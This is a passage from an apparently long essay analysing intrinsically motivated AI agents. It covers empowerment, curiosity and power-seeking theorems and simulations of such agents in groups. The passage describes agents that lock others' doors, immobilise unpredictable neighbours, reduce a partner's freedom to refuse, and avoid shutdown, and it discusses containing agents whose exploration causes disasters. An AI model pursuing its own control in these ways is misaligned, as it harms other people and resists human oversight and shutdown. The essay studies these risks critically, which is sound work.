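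If only A locks, A can reach 16 states (4 bits) and B can reach 2 (1 bit). If both lock, each agent's number of reachable states doubles and then falls to a quarter of that, which leaves each with 4 states (2 bits). A gets one more bit by locking whatever B does, with 4 instead of 3 if B leaves its door open and 2 instead of 1 if B locks. The same holds for B. Both therefore lock and end up with 2 bits each, when they would have had 3 if neither had locked.

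This is a prisoner's dilemma. At its only Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, both agents lock. Capdepuy computed a similar gap for a noisy two-state world in which each agent had more control in a different state. At the only equilibrium, each agent had about 0.06 bits, though both could have had about 0.15.

Small changes to the door example produce quite different games. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's empowerment in bits and the second is B's. Locking always reduces the other agent's empowerment by 2 bits.

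| Choices | Locker gains 1 bit | Locker loses 1 bit | Locker gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither locks | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Only A locks | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Only B locks | (1, 4) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Both lock | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

If each agent also needs the door it can lock, locking that door reduces its own empowerment by a bit, so neither agent has any reason to lock. Because they have a common interest, selfish agents leave both doors open. This is coordination, the second of the four grades of prosocial behaviour, because neither agent has to resist a temptation to lock.

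If locking neither helps nor hurts the locker, all four combinations are equilibria, including the one where both agents have only 1 bit. The objective then doesn't determine what the agents do, so their behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties, on errors in its estimates, or on tendencies left over from training. A gain of a hundredth of a bit would make locking the better choice, however many bits the other agent lost. Capdepuy's one-step well is a case of this kind.

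More generally, let g be the locker's gain and c the other agent's loss. The agents face a dilemma when g is positive but smaller than c. In their review of Capdepuy's work, Salge and colleagues also describe some settings where one agent can gain control only at the other's expense, and others where selfish agents all end up with a lot of control. They noted in 2013 that nobody had yet produced a full formal classification of these settings.

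Repetition can rescue cooperation in the dilemma. Suppose the agents meet again and again, and each leaves its door open until the other locks, after which it locks forever. An agent that adds up its discounted bits does better to keep its door open if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is at least 1/2. But this only works if the victim can retaliate. If locking is permanent, or if an agent with 1 bit left can no longer reach the other's door, the threat is empty.

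Changing whose empowerment an agent is rewarded for removes the dilemma, even when the agents meet only once. If A's reward is B's empowerment, locking always reduces A's reward by 2 bits, so A leaves the door open. If both agents maximise the sum of their empowerment, they get 6 bits when neither locks, 5 when one does and 4 when both do, so again neither locks. Capdepuy recommends that each agent in a competitive setting maximise some combination of its own empowerment and that of others.

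Maximising the sum protects an agent only when its loss would be bigger than the other's gain. If A gained 3 bits by locking and B lost 2, two agents that maximised the sum would agree to lock B in. Adding bits is the same as multiplying the numbers of reachable states, so this objective gives some weight to an even split. The product is 64 if each agent has 8 states, but only 32 if one has 16 and the other has 2. Even so, reducing B from 8 reachable states to one would subtract only 3 bits. The total would still rise if this let A go from 8 states to more than 64.

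### Neighbours as noise

An agent can also lose control when nobody takes anything from it. Suppose it sets a switch to on or off, and a neighbour going about its own business flips the switch 11% of the time. The agent can still produce two outcomes, which would be worth 1 bit, but we have to subtract the uncertainty that the flips add:

−0.11 log2(0.11) − 0.89 log2(0.89) ≈ 0.5 bits

The agent's empowerment therefore falls from 1 bit to about 0.5, although the neighbour interferes only about one time in nine. With ten such switches it falls from 10 bits to 5, which is equivalent to going from 1,024 reliable outcomes to 32.

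If the agent can immobilise the neighbour, it gets the other half back. This is true of any neighbour that is active nearby and hard to predict, as most people are, even if the neighbour isn't hostile and doesn't want anything the agent has.

If the neighbour flips the switch every time, the agent can choose the opposite of what it wants and keep its full bit of control. It loses all control if the neighbour flips the switch at random half the time. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv analyse a related case as a channel with two senders. The result is 1 if the agents act differently and 0 if they act alike, so an agent that knows the other's action has complete control. Capdepuy's thesis adds that the two can take turns if they share a signal, which gives them half a bit each on average.

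The agent could learn its neighbour's habits, arrange to take turns, move away or immobilise the neighbour. The formula doesn't include harm to the neighbour, so the agent's choice depends on how easy each option is and how much control it restores. Shutting people out of a room is easier than predicting them, so I expect agents to choose the harmful option fairly often unless something else deters them.

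A reliable partner has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent can reach 8 states alone, and a partner will fetch any one of four tools on request. The agent can now reach 32 combinations of state and tool, which gives it 5 bits of empowerment instead of 3. It would lose those 2 extra bits without the partner, so it has a selfish reason to protect the partner, for example by pulling it out of a well.

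However, the extra control comes from the partner's obedience. If the partner brings a randomly chosen wrong tool 11% of the time, its contribution drops from 2 bits to about 1.3. The agent could regain the difference by making the partner more compliant. It therefore has a reason to keep its partner capable, but also to reduce the partner's freedom to refuse. Capdepuy similarly suggests that agents that can model each other would try to control one another to secure their own control.

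### Control as a means and as an end

Many agents would want control even if they weren't rewarded for it, because control helps with other goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this old idea into theorems. It examines what optimal policies, those that earn the most reward possible, have in common across many reward functions.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a given state, they take the most reward an agent could earn from there under each reward function, leave out the reward for the state it is already in, and average:

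POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V*_R is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards under it. The fraction in front rescales the sum to an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the one with the higher reward, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With n such states, the average is n/(n + 1).

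The door example remains a dilemma under this measure if we treat each reachable state as a place where the agent can remain. Both agents have 0.89 when neither locks and 0.80 when both do. If only one locks, it has 0.94 and the other has 0.67. But the incentive to lock is weaker than under empowerment. Going from 8 options to 16 adds only about 0.05 to the value an agent can achieve for an average goal, and more options could never add more than 0.11. Empowerment rises by one bit every time the number of options doubles, as long as there are new states to reach.

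The central result is that, in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward might be able to end up in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18.

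The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the rearrangements favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this minimum to three-quarters for a case like the one above, and it rises further with the number of alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

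For an agent that maximises empowerment, this common means is the goal itself, so the exceptions no longer apply. A reward function can favour shutdown, but a shut-down agent has zero empowerment, the lowest possible score. Agents with other goals also give up options at some point, as when an agent that wants to reach a particular place goes there and stays. An agent that maximises empowerment has no other goal to give up its options for.

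These theorems concern one agent with power over its environment, and other people appear only as part of how that environment behaves, so the theorems don't show that most agents would harm people. An agent can keep its options open by staying switched on, which may hurt nobody, or by locking someone else's door. The theorems help explain why agents with many different goals would have reason to seek more options, but not how often one agent's gain is a loss for another.

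### The philosophers' objections

Philosophers have recently questioned how much these theorems tell us about dangerous AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents pursue it. Even the second claim is not enough for a catastrophe, which would also require agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

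Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He concludes that the theorems don't establish the claim about catastrophe. I think he is right, and Turner and colleagues make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible.

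But an agent rewarded only for its own empowerment has none of Thorstad's other values. We don't need an argument to get from "power would help" to "the agent will pursue it", because the agent was built to pursue power. How far it would go is still an open question, and depends on its abilities, sensors, horizon and surroundings. If designers combine empowerment with other rewards, Thorstad's point about competing values applies again.

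Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human morality too well to misread their goals disastrously. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer is weak evidence about what a model would do when acting on its own, and even weaker evidence about an agent trained from scratch on an empowerment reward, because that agent has never read anything about morality.

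Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, and finds at least an element of truth in it. But he objects that the existing theorems apply only to agents that maximise a discounted sum of separate rewards and face restricted kinds of choices. He instead uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, and cares only about the final outcome.

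In that setting, Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. A boat and a library card both open up possibilities, but which gives someone more power may depend on whether they want to travel or read. If so, we can't predict which they'll choose without knowing their goals. Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. He also discusses an objection by Gallow, who accepts that some goals are useful to almost any agent but doesn't think power is one of them.

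Empowerment avoids the ranking problem because once a designer has fixed the agent's actions, sensors and horizon, every state has a score in bits, and any two states can be compared. An agent with this objective is therefore more predictable than one with unknown goals.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter developed a mathematical ideal of curiosity, the knowledge-seeking agent. It begins with a set of hypotheses about how its world works and assigns each a probability. As observations come in, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most, and measures what it learns by how far the probabilities move:

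gain = Σ p_new(h) log2[p_new(h) / p_old(h)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h. If four hypotheses about what is behind a door are equally likely and opening it rules out three, the gain is log2(1/0.25) = 2 bits. If every hypothesis gives a coin the same chance of landing heads, flipping it teaches the agent nothing. Random static therefore doesn't trap this agent once it knows that the static is random.

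An agent that seeks information can run out of things to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that if the agent's starting probabilities over hypotheses have finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the agent can expect to gain at most about 20 bits over its whole existence. A rich enough set of hypotheses could take longer to exhaust than any period we care about, but the limit is still a reason to doubt that a curious AI would need people forever.

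A knowledge-seeking agent that destroys a source of information loses only what it could still have learned from that source. Suppose an experiment would yield 3 bits at once but kill the colony of animals it uses, while watching the living colony would yield 1 bit per step for eight steps. If the agent discounts future information by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, watching is worth about 5.7 bits, so it leaves the colony alive. With γ = 0.6, watching is worth only about 2.5 bits, so the agent does the experiment.

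### Exploring until something breaks

Theorists have also used knowledge-seeking to guide exploration in agents that otherwise maximise reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed one such agent, Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to begin an exploratory expedition the more it expects to learn from it.

In any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, Inq's expected reward eventually approaches the best possible from its situation at that time. Theorists call this strong asymptotic optimality. Optimality is judged against what the agent can still achieve, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would increase its expected reward.

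Cohen and colleagues then proved a theorem about what eventually happens to agents with this guarantee. With probability 1, any event that could show up in the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards either happens or becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible roughly means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't destroy itself has lost much of its normal ability to act. It acknowledges that the term would be odd for a chess program.

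The theorem makes one assumption about the world, called No Heaven. It assumes that, with rewards between 0 and 1, no course of action can make the agent's value approach 1, as near-perfect reward forever would. The agent can therefore never rule out a possible world in which an untried course of action leads to much higher reward. To be optimal in that world too, it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster within 500 attempts is at least 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and it approaches certainty as the attempts continue.

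The proof also applies if the disaster happens to someone else, such as the death of a bystander, provided it would affect what the agent observes. If the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause that death, it will eventually cause it. People could prevent this by permanently removing those opportunities, so the theorem is also an argument for containing such an agent.

Despite the paper's title, this result concerns reward-maximising agents that explore enough to become optimal in every computable world. It doesn't show that a pure knowledge-seeker would destroy itself. The theorem also doesn't specify when destruction would happen, so an agent could behave safely for a billion years and still satisfy it.

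Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. In a simple simulated world with permanent traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. This suggests that a desire for information is less dangerous when someone else chooses the experiments, though the safety of bystanders would then depend on the mentor's choices.

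### From ideal agents to trained ones

Nobody can build most of the agents in these proofs. Even empowerment becomes hard to compute as an agent looks further ahead. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five moves but about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. Practical agents therefore use short horizons or approximations, which can make them more or less dangerous depending on the situation. For example, an agent won't lock a door for an advantage that lies beyond its horizon, but it also won't spare a partner whose help it will need later.

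The pressure against unpredictable neighbours does carry over to trained agents. Belikov describes a common method in which a second model looks at the result and guesses which action the agent took. The reward is

r = log2 q(a|s, s′) − log2 π(a|s)

where q is the probability that the model gives to the action actually taken, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. In the switch example, an accurate model gives the true action a probability of 0.89 when the neighbour leaves the switch alone. The agent then earns about 0.83. When the neighbour flips the switch, the probability is 0.11 and the agent loses about 2.18. The average is the same 0.5 bits as before. A learning algorithm doesn't need a theory of other agents to respond to this. If blocking the neighbour stops the losses and the agent happens to try it, training will reinforce it.

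Gaining more control can remove an agent's motive to take control from others. Salge and colleagues describe this problem as the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". If an agent can get from any state to every state it can perceive, all states have the same score, so the objective gives it no reason to prefer one over another. In the door example, the agent would move from the first column of the table to the last. It would have no reason to lock the door, or to unlock a door it had locked while gaining control.

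Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brings the power-seeking theorems somewhat closer to real systems by extending them from optimal policies to learned ones. But designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among states, so a theorem about most reward functions doesn't give the probability that the next system will seek power. The theorems are better evidence that avoiding power-seeking takes deliberate effort than that any particular agent will do harm.

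The result about exploration applies least directly to current practice. If developers freeze a network's parameters after training, it no longer explores in the way the proof requires. The warning is more relevant to agents that keep learning in the world. Much of the theory behind reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always return to any earlier state, so that every mistake is reversible. Many simulations also restart after each episode, which restores anything a curious agent has broken.

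## Simulations of agents that maximise their own control

The door-locking game has two agents, four outcomes and numbers chosen in advance. In a simulation with its own physics, the way the agents' bodies and surroundings interact determines how much one agent gains by getting in another's way. Several groups have run agents with self-directed objectives in such simulations, with no points to collect and no team reward.

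### Other agents as noise on the line

The fullest treatment is *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin published in April 2026. It models each agent's actions as a message to that agent's own future state, and the other agents' actions as noise that interferes with the message.

At each moment the program goes through these steps:

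1. It predicts where every agent will be after a fixed time if nobody acts. It then calculates how much a small push by each agent along the way would change each agent's end state.
2. For each agent, it counts the effect of that agent's own pushes as signal. It counts the effect of everyone else's pushes as noise, on top of some fixed noise in the agent's sensor.
3. It gives the agent a limited budget of power and finds the mix of imagined pushes that would carry the most information to the agent's sensor.
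4. It does this for each agent in turn, and keeps going round until nobody's mix changes.
5. It uses the resulting empowerment values to choose each agent's real action.

If an agent senses a single number, such as an angle, its empowerment in bits is

½ log2(1 + S/(N + I))

where S is the strength of the signal, N is the sensor noise and I is the interference from other agents. With S = 15, N = 1 and no interference, the agent has 2 bits. If its neighbours add interference of 4, it has 1 bit.

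The third step uses water-filling to divide each agent's budget among different patterns of pushes. The patterns whose effects are least obscured by noise get the most, and some patterns get nothing. But each agent's pushes add noise for the other agents, so they have to divide their budgets again. Iterative water-filling repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. In both of the paper's experiments, each agent senses only one angle, so only one pattern is useful and it gets the whole budget.

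This equilibrium covers only the imagined pushes. To choose a real push, an agent looks for the one that leads to the next state with the highest empowerment, assuming that everyone else does nothing during that step. In practice it moves in the direction in which empowerment rises fastest. Then all the agents act and the program starts again. An agent never works out how another might respond to its behaviour, so the threat of retaliation can't sustain cooperation here, as it could in the repeated door-locking game.

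### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the first experiment, each of two agents turns the hinge of its own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. The agents look 1.3 seconds ahead. Neither gets a reward for keeping its pendulum upright, but the upright position gives high empowerment because a slight push decides which way the pendulum falls.

Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque, or turning force, available to each agent. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand up together. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither got upright.

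The paper calls the outcome where both agents are upright cooperative, but on the four-step scale it is coordination. It would count as cooperation against temptation only if each agent could hold the other down and refrained from doing so. Agents strong enough to dominate usually did, which fails even the lowest grade, avoiding harm, at least when the weaker agent could have stood up if left alone.

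Each agent's empowerment was also generally lower when both stood than when a single agent clearly dominated. This compares simulations with different torque limits, so it doesn't prove that an agent would gain by dominating a neighbour of equal strength. But it gives no reason to think that an agent able to stand alone would do better by sharing the upright position. The weaker pendulum's safety depended on how strong it was.

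The researchers then changed the right-hand agent's objective to the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left pendulum now got upright over a much larger range of torques, including some where it couldn't have righted itself when both agents were selfish. Giving the right-hand agent more torque extended that range further. A selfish agent can use its strength to hold its neighbour down, but it can use the same strength to lift the neighbour up if its objective is changed to the neighbour's empowerment. This is help, and the helper may give up some control over its own angle to provide it. But the designers specified whom to help and removed the helper's own control from its objective, so the result doesn't show that self-directed agents would ever reach the top grade.

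### A flock that splits in two

The second experiment simulated 125 agents on a flat surface whose edges wrap around. It started from the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Under this rule alone, the agents soon all move in the same direction. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control how it turned, and made its empowerment depend on how well it could control its own heading.

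Under the plain Vicsek rule, average empowerment fell as the flock lined up. An agent surrounded by neighbours that all face one way has trouble turning, because they keep pulling its heading back towards theirs. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock first formed thin strands and then a single band around the simulated world, with two streams of agents moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed well above its level under the plain rule.

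The usual measure of order in a flock would not detect this arrangement. It treats each agent's direction as an arrow of length 1, adds the arrows together, and divides the length of the total by the number of agents. The score is 1 if all the agents head north, but 0 if half head north and half head south, because the arrows cancel. Complete disorder also scores 0. The selfish flock scored close to 0 although its agents were far from scattered.

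The pattern also spread without long-range contact. Agents less than about 1.8 units apart influenced each other hundreds of times more strongly than agents in the next distance band, and agents farther apart than that had almost no influence on each other.

The streams are a mild case of coordination. They give agents more control on average than the plain flock would, and no agent has to give anything up. Some agents may still have less control than they would in the plain flock, though, and the only thing one agent can take from another in this simulation is some freedom to turn.

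The paper also includes a flock of 100 in which one agent, the leader, maximised its own empowerment and the other 99 maximised the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose. The leader moved against the rest of the flock, while the followers lined up with each other and gave up their freedom of direction. Judged by outcomes alone, the followers sacrificed their own freedom to help the leader, but their objective gave that freedom no weight. The result is also an early warning about other-directed objectives, since a group can serve one member very well while everyone else loses control.

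### Why other agents with open futures flock together

Agents with a similar objective did almost the opposite in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019), which simulated 50 discs on an endless plane. Each disc has a retina with 40 sensors, each covering 9 degrees. A sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field of view, and 0 otherwise. At each step, a disc can go straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right.

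To choose a move, the disc simulates every sequence of four moves, assuming that all the others will keep going straight, and records what its retina would register at each point. It then picks the first move that leads to the largest number of different views. For a retina with only four sensors, a move that leads to the views 1010, 1000, 1000 and 1010 scores 2, because only two distinct views appear. A move that leads to 1010, 1000, 1100 and 1011 scores 4, so the disc would choose it instead.

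Discs that followed this rule formed a tight flock with an order score of about 0.98, close to that of real starlings. The rule's preference for variety leads to this uniform behaviour because it applies to future views, and a disc flying close beside others on the same course can change its view in many ways by shifting position slightly.

Both papers use objectives that keep futures open, but the agents differ in what they sense and in how neighbours affect them.

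| | Shah and colleagues | Charlesworth and Turner |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent senses | Its own heading | Which directions contain neighbours |
| Physical effect of neighbours | They pull its heading towards theirs | None |
| How it treats others' actions | As noise | As predictable straight flight |
| Its score if alone | High, because nothing interferes | The lowest possible, because its view is always blank |
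| Outcome | Two opposed streams | One aligned flock |

Shah and colleagues give the choice of sensor as a reason for the difference, and the fourth row makes this plausible. Having no neighbours gives more control to an agent that senses its own heading, but leaves an agent that senses only neighbours with nothing to control. However, the two papers also differ in their physics and in how agents predict each other, so finding out how much the sensor matters would require testing both kinds in the same world.

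The 2019 flock is also an example of coordination, and it holds together only under some conditions. When the discs looked fewer than four steps ahead, they left the main group more and more often. If they started far apart or facing different ways, the flock broke up into smaller groups, because no disc could reach the single flock within its horizon. The number of sensors also mattered, because with too many, every view is unique and all moves score the same. A follow-up, *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), again produced aligned groups, but also groups that stayed together without a common direction, some of which circled.

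The discs also collided between a hundred and a thousand times less often than in a control comparison, which looks like avoiding harm. Charlesworth and Turner present this as emergent rather than built in, but their planning rule treats any future after an overlap as unreachable, even though the discs can pass through each other unharmed. A disc that collides therefore loses all the views it would have had afterwards, only because the designers chose to stop counting there. The rule resembles the end-of-game signal that Burda and colleagues had to remove from their Atari games. Without it, the discs might avoid each other much less.

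Flocking also doesn't show what an agent is maximising. Charlesworth and Turner trained a neural network to copy 10 million of the discs' decisions, and it produced much the same flock without counting future views.

### Crowds that need each other

Sensors that register other agents can also make crowds form. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked when two agents gain control by being together. They put two agents with L-shaped bodies on an 8-by-8 grid, where a move fails if it would make the bodies overlap. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of information about the other's.

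The agents gained empowerment only if they could collide and could also sense something about each other. The researchers read this as a natural drive towards collaboration, but the agents could affect each other only by getting in the way. A neighbour is useful here because it is an object whose position an agent can affect, just as a trapped agent in Capdepuy's well gives the other agent one more thing to change. The gains were also tiny, with empowerment below 0.02 bits throughout. This result doesn't reach any of the four grades, because obstructing someone in a way that you can perceive does them no good in itself.

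With more agents, empowerment was highest when the grid was moderately crowded. An agent had few neighbours to sense on a nearly empty grid and could hardly move on a packed one.

The largest run had 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. Each sensed only the number of agents in the 7-by-7 square around it, and moved towards whichever count had given agents the most control so far. The program updated the control value of each count after every million moves. Dense clusters formed, some surrounded by a ring of agents like a membrane, and some structures pulsed between high and low density. Average empowerment rose sharply when certain structures appeared, but none of them lasted. The agents' behaviour changed the crowd and therefore which counts gave control, so the agents eventually followed a different rule.

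The clusters in these pictures show organisation and at most brief coordination. The agents gathered because their only sensor counted neighbours, so an isolated agent had almost nothing to influence. An agent deep inside a dense cluster may be unable to move at all, and we can't tell from a higher average how the agents in the middle fared.

Capdepuy and colleagues later looked for an upper limit on what coordination can add when agents share an environment. They searched small worlds with two agents, two actions each and four possible outcomes. Coordination at most doubled the information that the pair could jointly send into the environment, and they found no exception when they searched worlds with other numbers of actions. In most of the small worlds, only one agent could send at its maximum rate, and doing so restricted the other. Even two perfectly coordinated agents may therefore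 have to decide which of them gets control.

### Builders and their successors

An agent can also benefit others through the lasting changes it makes to its environment. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) put one agent in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. It could walk, climb one block at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. The program estimated 15-step empowerment by trying 10,000 random action sequences and counting how many different places the agent could reach. After about 100 steps, the agent had built something like a staircase to the upper part of its world. An agent acting at random left the ground almost unchanged.

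A similar agent that replaces the builder can use the stairs immediately. In the maze from the original work on empowerment, by contrast, an agent gained control by moving to a better spot, which did not help later agents.

But the successor has to have a similar body. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) compared agents that climb, agents that walk only on level ground, and agents that fly. They let one type rebuild the world and then calculated how much control the other types would have had in it. The flyer would have had less control in the climber's world than in one it had built itself, and so would the climber in the flyer's world. Blocks are obstacles to a flyer, so it clears away what a climber would use as steps.

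When a stream of lava divided the world, the same agents usually took a block from the ground, placed it over the lava and crossed. When lava spread from a corner, they built islands, dug caves or held the lava back with dams and trenches, and none died in about 50 trials. They needed no separate penalty for dying, since a dead agent has no empowerment.

The staircase ranks no higher than avoiding harm on the four-step scale. A successor benefits from it, but the builder doesn't adjust to the successor or give anything up for it. The builder also worked alone, so these runs can't show whether it would take blocks from another agent's stairs or bury a neighbour while digging.

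In the 2013 paper, Salge and Polani suggested that a group of such agents could jointly rebuild their world to everyone's benefit, like insects building a hive, but they did not simulate this. A year later, Salge and colleagues were more cautious. They thought that building together would probably require attention, communication and some ability to predict the others, because neighbours can act as noise. Agents might also "cooperate" by improving different parts of the world, far from each other.

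### Why groups choose the same door

Other work uses the options agents will have in the future to explain why groups stick together. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2015) describes a group choosing between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but nobody knows which is which. The model assigns each agent to one of the five final options at random, works out which door it must have taken, and averages over the two possible arrangements.

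With eight agents, all of them take the same door about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each had tossed a coin. Most of the futures lie behind one of the doors, so agents that are spread evenly over the futures tend to make the same first choice.

From a more general version of the model they derive a rule for individuals. If A agents have already taken the first door and B have taken the second, the next agent takes the first door with probability

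(A + 1)/(A + B + 2)

If five agents have gone one way and one the other, the next agent follows the majority three times out of four. Following others can protect a group. If each agent has a 10% chance of spotting a hidden threat and otherwise picks a side at random, an agent on its own avoids the threat 55% of the time. In a group of eight where everyone follows whoever spots the threat, agents avoid it about 78% of the time. The model comes close to this rate when dead ends are common.

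This kind of agreement is coordination, since everyone gains from following a warning. But Mann and Garnett don't claim that the individuals are maximising anything. They see no clear reason why an animal or a person would want more entropy in its future, and use the principle to predict a group's behaviour from an observer's uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the model has no clear way to handle members with conflicting preferences, so we can't use it to predict whether the group would stay together when one member could gain by leaving.

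### The agent that opens the fence

The result closest to altruism comes from work on maximum occupancy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, put an agent in an arena with a pet that moves at random. A fence confines the pet but not the agent, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. The program includes the pet's position in the agent's state.

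The researchers kept α, the weight on variety in the agent's actions, at 1 and varied β, the weight on unpredictability in its next state. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it began. As β rose, the fence stayed open longer, and with β at 1 it was open nearly all the time.

The pet's random steps explain this. On a grid with diagonal moves, a pet in the open has nine choices, counting staying put, so its next position carries log2(9), or about 3.17, bits. Beside a closed fence it has only six choices, or 2.58 bits. Opening the fence therefore gives the agent about 0.59 more bits whenever the pet is next to the fence. But to get them, the agent has to leave the lever alone, which slightly reduces the variety of its own actions.

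Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, though they put "altruistic" in quotation marks when they explain it. The description has some merit, because the pet gets more room and the agent gives up some freedom of action. People may also be kind to animals partly because they enjoy watching them run about.

However, the agent is rewarded because it finds the pet hard to predict. It would treat a balloon drifting at random the same way. If the pet walked a fixed route, the agent would get no reward from it wherever it was, so it would have no reason to let the pet out, even if the pet wanted to go. The same term in the formula also drew some of the paper's other agents into a room where every move sent them to a random neighbouring cell. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food.

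Changing the sign of β should reverse the result. The researchers point out that a negative β approximates empowerment, because the agent then prefers outcomes it can predict. They didn't run this version with the pet, but such an agent would have a reason to keep the fence closed.

With the fence open, the agent gives up some variety in its actions but gains more than that in the same reward, so this does not reach the fourth grade, help at a loss to the agent. The pet benefits as a side effect, which ranks the result no higher than avoiding harm, and it holds only while β is large enough. When β is 0, the objective gives no weight to the pet's confinement.

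### What toy physics can and cannot show

Simple worlds help show what a behaviour depends on. When Shah and colleagues varied the torque but kept the objective the same, the outcome changed from domination to both agents standing. This refutes any general claim that agents driven by empowerment dominate others, or that they cooperate, unless the claim specifies how strong the agents are and how they affect each other.

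These simulations are much less useful for the upper half of the scale, because none of them offered an agent a clear choice between a selfish gain and a larger shared one, or let it lose food or energy by helping. The door-locking game would be easy to build in a world of blocks, where several agents could wall up doors. Until someone runs an experiment like that, the absence of betrayal in a flock is weak evidence of restraint, because the agents have so little to gain by betraying each other.

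The agents also start with a model of how their world works, which real systems have to learn. Shah and colleagues' method considers only small deviations from what would happen if nobody acted, so it may miss plans that depend on a large, drawn-out intervention, whether they trap a neighbour or rescue one.

Shah and colleagues connect their work to teams of robots and to groups of AI agents that each pursue a local objective. The pendulums are the most worrying precedent for such groups, because agents often differ greatly in strength outside the laboratory. But two pendulums joined by a tendon can't move apart, trade or call for help, and the simulations don't show how often a stronger agent would still hold a weaker one down if the agents could do these things.

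## Simulations of agents driven by curiosity or prediction

Although an unpredictable neighbour takes some control away from an agent driven by empowerment, it gives a curious agent something to learn. If that were enough to hold its attention, curious agents left to themselves would seek each other out. In April 2025, three researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether they do.

### Do curious agents prefer company?

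*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulates a game that psychologists designed for people. Two players each use a mouse to move a marker around a circle. A player feels a buzz when their marker crosses the other player, an object that never moves, or the other player's shadow, which moves along with that player at a fixed distance. The buzz feels the same in all three cases, but both players feel it when one crosses the other, while a player who crosses a shadow feels it alone. Pairs of people spend most of their time interacting with each other, and they find each other by taking turns to move.

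In the simulation, the circle has a circumference of 1 and each shadow lies 0.2 away from its owner. At each of 100 steps, an agent can stay still or move 0.05 in either direction. It receives only its own position, whether it was crossing anything, and its last action and reward. It can therefore tell its partner from a shadow only by whether the crossings respond to its actions.

Each agent also had a small neural network that predicted, with confidence p, whether the next step would bring a crossing. The curiosity reward was

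r = 1 − p if the prediction was right

r = p^n if the prediction was wrong

The exponent n makes the reward for a mistake rise steeply as confidence approaches certainty. With n = 4, a wrong prediction made with 95% confidence earns 0.81 and a right one earns 0.05. At 60% confidence, a wrong prediction earns 0.13 and a right one earns 0.40. Once its predictor is good, an agent earns most by setting up a situation where the prediction is highly confident and then making it fail, much as a scientist tries to refute a firm hypothesis.

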